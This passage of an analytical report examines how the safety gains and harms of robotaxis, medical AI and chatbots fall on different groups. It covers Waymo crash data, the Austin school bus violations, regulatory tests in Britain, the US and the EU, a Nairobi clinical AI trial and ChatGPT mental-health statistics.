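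The human crash rate is far less certain for minor bumps. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, gives two estimates of how often human drivers in San Francisco have a collision of any kind. Adjusted police records give 10.5 per million miles, while instruments fitted to a fleet of mostly ride-hailing cars give 64.9. A company could look better or worse than human drivers depending on which estimate it chose, so injury crashes are the better measure.

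According to the blog Intelligibberish (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that Waymo recently moved towards end-to-end machine learning, so the earlier system's record may not predict how the new one behaves. Waymo combines data from all its software releases, arguing that smaller samples would make the comparison less reliable and that it tests each release before launch. But a fault introduced by one update can put people at risk without noticeably changing the average.

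The human figure also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from its newer vehicles, which would be the kind of risk subsidy Koopman and Widen describe. Waymo cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models. Newer vehicles seem to explain little of the difference. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

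Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. At the American rate of about 40,000 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce only three or four deaths. The evidence that its cars have a positive risk balance is therefore strong for injuries, but not yet for deaths.

### Which road users gain

The average fall of 82% covers very different results for different types of crash.

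| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All types, including others | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

Pedestrians and cyclists benefit more than average, and motorcyclists benefit about as much. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, unlike the robotaxis in Koopman's hypothetical case, don't generally shift risk onto people outside them. With only seven crashes, the real reduction for pedestrians could be anywhere from about 84% to 97%, but even 84% would be a large improvement.

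The smallest gain is in rear-end crashes, which account for almost half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 crashes can include those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, as well as any in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. This result is also the most sensitive to the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 23%.

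An earlier study by Waymo staff, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash significantly more common than with human drivers. By June 2026, the figures for airbag crashes still left some doubt about two types. Waymo had nine head-on crashes against 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes (those that follow an earlier collision) against 30 expected, but neither difference was statistically significant.

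The reduction in injury crashes also differs by city, at 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected with human drivers, so it has a large effect on the overall figure of 82%, which overstates the benefit to people in Los Angeles.

All these figures are rates per mile, so they don't account for any miles that robotaxis could add to the roads. Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the human rate, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride may not replace a car journey, in which case it adds a small risk to people on the street.

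### Groups too small to measure

Waymo publishes its results by city and type of crash, but not by the age, disability or skin tone of the people hurt. The federal crash reports it uses record only the worst injury in each crash, so they don't show how many people were injured.

For large groups, the published total is enough to rule out an increase in the risk of an injury crash. Suppose all seven pedestrian crashes had injured women. At 95% confidence, seven crashes are compatible with a true average of up to about 13 over this distance. Human drivers would have been expected to have 93 crashes. If more than 13 of those, or about 14%, would have injured women, then women's risk must have fallen. The same is true of any group above that share, assuming the estimate for human drivers is right.

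A much smaller group could be worse off without anyone being able to tell. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of expected pedestrian injury crashes, or 0.93 over 271.3 million miles. If their true risk from Waymo's cars is r times their risk from human drivers, then

chance of seeing no injury crashes = e^(−0.93r)

| Wheelchair users' risk, compared with human driving | Expected injury crashes | Chance of seeing none |
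|---|---|---|
| 93% lower, as for pedestrians overall | 0.07 | 93% |
| The same | 0.93 | 39% |
| Twice as high | 1.86 | 16% |
| Three times as high | 2.79 | 6% |

Researchers usually rule out a possibility only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. A risk three times as high would still produce no injuries 6% of the time, so even a record with no injuries could not rule it out.

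To rule out any increase in injuries to wheelchair users, Waymo's cars would have to injure none over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to injure three. That distance is roughly 875 million miles (271.3 million × 3/0.93). A single injury would raise it to about 1.4 billion miles, even if wheelchair users were much safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. A regulator enforcing a no-worse-off rule for such a group would therefore need a test that doesn't require waiting for crash counts.

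### Testing pedestrian detectors

Researchers can instead test the software that finds people in camera images. Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023). They labelled the people in the photographs by apparent age and gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for one American collection. The table shows the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

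| | All photographs | Night only |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 44.0% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, by an average of 20 percentage points. Children's smaller size is a likely reason, since the people the detectors missed tended to appear small in the image. The detectors missed women more often than men at night, but not by day.

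The skin-tone result changed after it became public. In August 2023, King's College London announced in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* that detection was 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people, and that the gap grew in poor light. The revised paper supports neither claim. On average, the detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly less often, by less than half a percentage point, and the difference at night was not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors had a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often.

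The detectors were tested on single photographs, not in deployed cars. A Waymo car has an array of sensors and can detect a pedestrian repeatedly as it approaches. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argued in the announcement that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems and so must have the same problems. That is an inference, because manufacturers don't disclose their detection software. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes also suggest that its cars miss far fewer people than detectors that miss a quarter of adults.

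The study has no human baseline either, and human drivers may also find a small child harder to see than an adult. The results are a good reason to test deployed cars with child-sized dummies, but they don't show that driverless cars put children at greater risk than human drivers do.

### School buses in Austin

The best-documented failure of Waymo's cars also concerns children and involves the setting Koopman and Widen chose for their hypothetical. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving past them.

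Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and moved off while children could still be crossing.

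NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely already happened.

In Austin, cameras on school buses had recorded several Waymo cars passing illegally. On 5 November Waymo assured the school district that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyers replied with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code* (2025), a letter listing 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after the assurance. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

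The district demanded that Waymo stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This was a request for selective deployment by time of day. Waymo refused. A district representative quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". On 24 November, NHTSA asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether Waymo had stopped service at those times and whether it planned a recall.

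Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions linked to the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Its statement in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) also cited its overall record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That record is impressive, but it covers pedestrians in general, so it couldn't settle a complaint about children at bus stops.

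Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*, Austin's school police chief described a pass on 1 December, when the bus's lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had documented 23 incidents and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, had opened its own case. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass on 25 March, while children were boarding.

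### People's part in the violations

At least one later violation had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a four-lane Austin street on 12 January. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

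A Waymo and five other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo had referred the decision to a remote worker, who got it wrong. Any comparison with human drivers therefore has to count remote staff's mistakes as part of the system's performance.

Human drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 42 million times a year, or about 13 times per million miles driven, according to a survey-based estimate cited by Education Week. Waymo's rate in Austin that autumn may have been similar. Austin accounts for about 8% of all the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. If that share also applied to Waymo's two million miles a week, its cars drove about two million miles in Austin during the 13 weeks or so before the district's letter. Nineteen passes would then be nearly ten per million miles.

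These rates come from different methods, so they can't establish whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. But they suggest that children at bus stops got little of the safety improvement that pedestrians in general got. Waymo reviewed figures on human drivers before deciding on the recall. Publishing those figures alongside the number of stopped buses its cars met would allow a proper comparison.

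Stopping service during the hours the district named would also have carried a risk. If Waymo's cars drove evenly through the week, they covered about 38,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours. Human drivers there have about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo, so if they had driven those miles instead, one would expect about one extra injury crash every ten weeks. At the rate in the district's letter, Waymo's cars would have passed about 15 stopped buses in the same period.

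If only total harm matters, refusing to stop service was defensible unless an illegal pass was very likely to injure a child, or the injury would be far worse than in a typical crash. Someone who puts children's safety first could still object, because most of the people who benefited from continued service were not the children at risk.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. He suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Doing so during school bus hours would have kept the service running and better protected the children until the company had shown that its fix worked.

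NHTSA now doubts that Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of the company's own fleet according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

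Without the total and the dates, "most" doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period since the fix includes perhaps 35 school weeks. If 40 of 100 incidents came before the fix and 60 after, the weekly average would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was driving more. So the fix could have helped a great deal and still left a fault that Waymo should have found.

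### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the street from between two vehicles. The empty Waymo braked from 17 mph but still hit her, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo says its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026).

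The speed limit was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. That difference may have mattered, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much distance as braking from about 16 mph to a standstill (17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9). If Waymo's figures are right, a car still doing 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her.

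NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed enough caution, given the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars nearby. Comparing the car with an average human driver only partly answers this. The car was 8 mph below the limit, and many human drivers might have been going faster and hit the child harder, but a careful driver who saw children arriving for school might have stayed at 15 mph for another 40 feet.

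## What laws and regulators require when one group bears the harm

British law would compare the Santa Monica car with a careful driver instead of an average one. American road-safety regulators look for a specific fault that creates an unreasonable risk. Rules on medical devices and discrimination use other tests. None of these rules exactly matches any of the four positions, and several are still drafts or don't yet apply.

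### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a system for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Section 1 defines "safely" only as "to an acceptably safe standard", and requires the transport secretary to judge this mainly by a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

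The first aim is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The second aim applies the total-harm position to a whole country. Neither aim covers how the remaining harm is distributed.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose 2022 joint report led to the Act, had wanted the standard to cover this. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders told them that automated vehicles should not put any existing group at greater risk, even if they saved lives overall. The commissions expected the published standard to reflect this no-worse-off rule. They also pointed out that ministers must have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination, which requires them to consider the problem but doesn't guarantee any particular result. They suggested measuring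 whether disabled road users face more risk than before.

The government published a draft of the principles in June, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The accompanying text says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group of road users. But draft principle 6 is weaker, requiring vehicles to avoid only "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The commissions' version would rule out the cars in the earlier example, which cut total deaths by 10% but killed 30% more pedestrians. Under the draft, a minister would have to decide whether a 30% rise is disproportionate, and the draft gives no guidance on what to compare it with.

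In a city, the total-harm test can protect pedestrians better than that example suggests. Transport for London told the commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. Cars that halved the harm to occupants but raised it by 10% for the other three groups would prevent about 288 casualties and add about 315, so they would fail the total-harm test. The two tests conflict more where most casualties are car occupants.

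The draft contains no numerical target. The Department for Transport argues that British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, and that crash figures arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. It proposes judging the car's behaviour instead, such as whether it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic law. This suits small groups because an examiner can watch how a car responds to a wheelchair user without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of crash data. Behaviour tests can't show that good behaviour leads to fewer injuries on the road, so the Act also requires the government to report on the vehicles' performance every year.

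The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The trade body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). There doesn't appear to be a final version yet, and the government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved one.

Driverless taxis could arrive sooner under a separate permit system. In London, these permits require Transport for London's consent. *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) found that the vehicles on trial there are not wheelchair accessible. A safety test would not detect this kind of harm. Wheelchair users who can't board a robotaxi are no worse off at first, but they would be if robotaxis put accessible taxis out of business.

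### Recalls for a single fault

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and can sell them without regulators' prior approval. NHTSA can seek a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen say that judgement weighs factors including how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design was feasible. They write that, in practice, NHTSA applies the test to one feature or behaviour at a time. Tesla, for example, recalled cars that didn't come to a full stop at stop signs. Banning a whole vehicle because its overall crash rate was too high would be a dramatic change for the agency.

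A good overall record doesn't excuse a specific failure. Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses, even though it had reported no collisions from the fault and far fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers cause. Koopman and Widen point out that courts likewise don't let 40 years of perfect driving excuse a driver who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash.

Like the no-worse-off rule, the defect test can protect a small group whose losses barely affect the total, but it doesn't require a baseline for that group. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the fault led to a recall even though human drivers there may have passed them just as often.

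The test is weaker when a group is harmed but the system has no obvious fault. In the earlier example, a car that passes slightly closer to cyclists causes five more cyclist deaths in a billion trips. An investigator who examined those crashes one by one might find nothing wrong with the car. Total figures for cyclists would reveal the pattern, but a regulator that looks for individual faults has less reason to collect them.

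### How pulse oximeters passed

Medical regulators usually test a device before doctors use it, but pooled results can conceal a failure in one group. The accuracy measure for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, shows how. It compares each reading with a blood sample from the same person:

A_rms = √(sum of (oximeter reading − blood sample)² / number of readings)

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that common fingertip pulse oximeters have a typical (root-mean-square) error of no more than 3 percentage points, and that manufacturers test them on at least two people with dark skin or 15% of participants, whichever was larger. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten people, taking the same number of readings from each, and the typical error is 1.5 points for the eight with lighter skin and 5 points for the two with darker skin. The pooled error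 is √(0.8 × 1.5² + 0.2 × 5²), or about 2.6 points, so the device passes.

Many manufacturers may not have followed even this advice, which was not binding. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter. Only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

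FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft replacement for the agency's 2013 advice, would have manufacturers compare errors across skin tones as well as pooling them. An expert panel had told the agency in 2022 that the devices' poorer performance on dark skin put patients at greater risk, although other factors, such as weak blood flow, explained some of the difference. The draft recommends testing about 150 people instead of ten, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. MedTech Dive reports that devices that performed comparably for everyone would be prominently labeled as such. According to Undark (2025), makers of existing oximeters could submit their data for a 30-day review, and the FDA would publish a list of the devices it had reviewed.

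The draft's approach resembles the demand for equal performance, but adds an overall accuracy limit to discourage levelling down. Without that limit, an oximeter that was equally inaccurate on every skin tone would pass. The draft doesn't address whether patients are better off with the device than without it. That could depend on whether the device is used in a hospital that can take a blood sample or in a home where the alternative is no reading.

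The proposal has no legal force. The FDA still described it as a draft in June 2026, and even a final version would contain only recommendations.

### Reporting results for each group

The FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-based medical devices by early 2026. Many products reach the American market through a process that requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device is compared with an older device rather than with a doctor, so it can meet the requirement even if both devices work badly for the same group.

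FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, another draft from January 2025, recommends how developers should test these products. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft mentions measures such as sensitivity and false positives, and subgroup analysis as a check for bias. As with the chest X-ray studies, these results wouldn't show whether a group was worse off unless the developer also tested doctors.

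An FDA agenda puts the final version of this guidance on its lower-priority list. Taylor (2026) reported in October 2026 that the agency's plans for fiscal year 2027 included AI guidance (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version also wouldn't cover all the AI that hospitals use, because the FDA regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

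The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, turns similar expectations into legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative, taking account of the people on whom the system will be used. It also requires developers to look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act sets no maximum performance gap between groups and doesn't require a comparison with human performance.

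These duties come closest to supporting selective deployment, because a hospital would learn from the required information which groups a system serves badly. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include some predictions of reoffending. The date is now 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, a group that included medical devices under the 2024 Act.

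### Disparate impact in three steps

American discrimination law can apply even when a practice looks neutral and nobody intended harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. Courts ask three questions in order:

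1. Does a particular practice cause a substantial disparity between groups? The person suing has to prove this.
2. Does the practice serve a legitimate need? The defendant has to prove this, and in employment the practice must be related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Could another practice meet that need with less disparity? The person suing can still win by identifying one that the defendant refused to adopt.

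The health software that predicted spending instead of sickness shows how the steps work, although employment rules don't govern it. It gave Black patients fewer places on an extra-help programme than equally sick white patients, which is a disparity. The health system could reply that it needed some way to choose patients. But predicting illness would have met that need better and given more places to sick Black patients, so the software would fail at the third step.

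The first step depends on how a court measures disparity. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In the worked example, the system is right in 95% of group A's cases and 80% of group B's. The ratio of those accuracy rates is 84%, so the system would pass, even though its error rate for group B is 20%, four times the 5% rate for group A.

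Disparate impact analysis also compares outcomes between groups, not each group's outcomes before and after a system is introduced. In the Virginia pretrial data, the tool would have detained about two-thirds fewer Black defendants than the judges did, but the ratio of Black to white detention rates would have been higher. By that ratio, the judges would count as the less discriminatory alternative.

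The test is closest to equal performance, but it allows a gap that nobody can close without sacrificing a legitimate aim, so it doesn't require levelling down. It gives developers a strong reason to look for versions like the New York bail model that kept each racial group's share of the jail population constant and cut crime almost as much as the version without that constraint.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. It directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and began the repeal of related regulations. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

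Patients and defendants have less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations covering race in federally funded programmes. That left enforcement to agencies, and the Justice Department repealed its version of those regulations in December 2025.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 regulation, § 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Hospitals and doctors must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to search seems not to cover a model whose only input is an X-ray, even if it misses more disease in Black women, though the general ban still applies. The regulation binds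 the people who use a tool rather than the company that built it, and is closer to a duty to repair than to any of the four positions.

### When liability falls on the doctor

A doctor who worries about being held responsible for a biased tool could stop using it for the patients it serves less well. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) modeled this problem mathematically in *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability*. They based the model on § 92.210, which they treat as current law.

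In the model, a doctor must choose between two treatments, only one of which is right. She may start with any degree of confidence in either treatment, and she consults an AI tool only when she is unsure enough for its advice to be worth the cost. The company that makes the tool earns a fee each time she uses it. Improving accuracy costs the company more for disadvantaged patients, so it may make the tool less accurate for them. If it does, and the doctor follows a wrong recommendation for one of those patients, she faces a legal cost.

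If she cares equally about her patient's interests and her own, she uses the AI for this share of disadvantaged patients:

share = 2ρ − 1 − 2(1 − ρ)ℓ/b − 2(c − r)/b

Here ρ is the AI's accuracy for these patients, b is the benefit of the right treatment, and ℓ is the expected legal cost. c is the patient's burden from AI use, such as a fee or discomfort with the technology, and r is the doctor's reward for using it. The table applies the formula to an AI that is right 80% of the time, with b at 100 points, c at 15 and r at 10.

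| Legal cost of following a wrong recommendation | Disadvantaged patients for whom she uses AI | Average gain per disadvantaged patient from having AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 points |
| 50 | 30% | 2.25 points |
| 100 | 10% | 1.25 points |
| 120 | 2% | 0.29 points |

Some liability helps these patients because it removes the doctor's incentive to use the AI when it isn't worth the cost to them. A legal cost of 50 reduces her use to the level that is best for them. A legal cost above 100 leaves them worse off than no liability would, because she stops using the AI in cases where it would have helped.

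The table keeps the AI's accuracy fixed, but in the full model the company can improve it. As liability rises and doctors use the tool less, the company loses fees and has more reason to improve accuracy for disadvantaged patients. For some values, use of the AI for these patients falls at first and then recovers. Above a certain level of liability, the company makes the tool equally accurate for everyone, which removes the doctor's legal risk. In Luan and colleagues' calculated examples, the best liability for patients as a whole was just below or just above this level.

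Requiring equal accuracy from the start can hurt both groups. Suppose the groups are the same size, accuracy costs 50% more to improve for disadvantaged patients, and liability is close to zero. With the same values for b, c and r, the company offers 69% accuracy for advantaged patients and 63% for disadvantaged ones under one fee that satisfies the model's conditions. A mandate brings both to 65%. The average result falls from 74.16 to 74.00 points for advantaged patients and from 74.05 to 74.00 for disadvantaged ones. Disadvantaged patients do worse despite the better accuracy because doctors respond by using the AI for more of them, including many for whom it isn't worth the cost.

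The losses are tiny, and they depend on a problem that existed before the mandate. Without any AI, both groups would average 75 points. Under the model's formulas, when liability is near zero, better accuracy can hurt disadvantaged patients on average only if doctors already use the tool so much that those patients would do better without it. Changing how doctors are paid for using AI would address this overuse directly, and Luan and colleagues recommend considering payment alongside liability.

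The model shows what could happen, but it contains no data on whether doctors withdraw AI from some patients. It leaves out malpractice claims, which might discourage doctors from withdrawing AI if patients could sue them for ignoring good advice. It also assumes that the doctor knows the tool's accuracy for each group, which few published studies report.

The most important assumption is that any shortfall in accuracy for disadvantaged patients creates legal risk, even when the tool helps them. Under that assumption, a doctor in the second worked case, where people err in 30% of group B's cases and the system errs in 20%, would risk liability for using a system that helps B's patients. The actual regulation requires only reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination. If regulators accepted evidence that a tool improves on existing care for each group, doctors would have less reason to withhold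 it from the patients it helps.

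## Whom general-purpose AI models fail, and compared with what

A regulator can judge whether a medical tool improves on existing care by comparing it with the doctors who would otherwise do the same job. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is used for many different jobs. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, for purposes as different as learning a skill and dealing with the health system. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web, asked a friend or done nothing.

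The human baseline therefore differs between users even when they ask the same question. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and it misleads 30% of them, whoever they are.

| What they would have done otherwise | People | Misled without the chatbot | Misled with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a doctor | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Searched the web | 500 | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Guessed | 300 | 180 (60%) | 90 (30%) |
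| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |

The chatbot is better on average, but it misleads three times as many of the people who would otherwise have seen a doctor. Breaking down its accuracy by age, sex or race could miss this group entirely, because its members are linked by a decision not to make an appointment, which nobody records.

Even a detailed account of one person's life may not show what would have happened without AI. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT but not her therapist, parents or best friend about her suicidal thoughts. She might otherwise have told one of them, or nobody.

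### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Researchers can set the baseline by deciding who gets the model. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. When it detects a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the clinician must read. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship.

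*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, implying errors in roughly 34% of visits without it and 29% with it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

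Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients did better with almost the same tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But officers with the tool weren't spread evenly across the clinics, which can distort a simple comparison. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that patients benefited, although it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

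The tool did improve the officers' notes, which were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. One reason this didn't clearly help patients may be that about 98% of them had no treatment failure anyway. Another may be how officers used the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought officers were justified in how they chose to respond to the advice in only 28% of cases.

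Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied by age or sex. But only 136 of the patients in the analysis were over 55. At a failure rate of about 2%, about three failures would be expected among them, far too few to reveal harm. The trial also excluded people who lacked the mental capacity to consent, so its result is no guide to the group for whom chatbots have caused the most concern.

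### People in mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. The last column multiplies those shares by the 900 million weekly users the company reported in February 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
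| Psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

These numbers are rough. The rows overlap because some people show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that small changes in method could substantially alter the rates. A detector that wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 1,000 would add about 900,000 people to the count.

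The table also doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any population of 900 million includes many people in distress. To estimate the harm, one would need to calculate

people made worse = users × share in distress × share of those who get a bad reply × share of those whom the bad reply makes worse

OpenAI has published figures for the first two terms. For the third, it says only that bad replies in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65% after an update. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, about 22,000 of the 630,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania would still get a bad reply each week. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, about 2,200 would. The fourth term depends on how these people would have fared without ChatGPT, which the company's data can't show. A full account would also subtract the people whom good replies helped.

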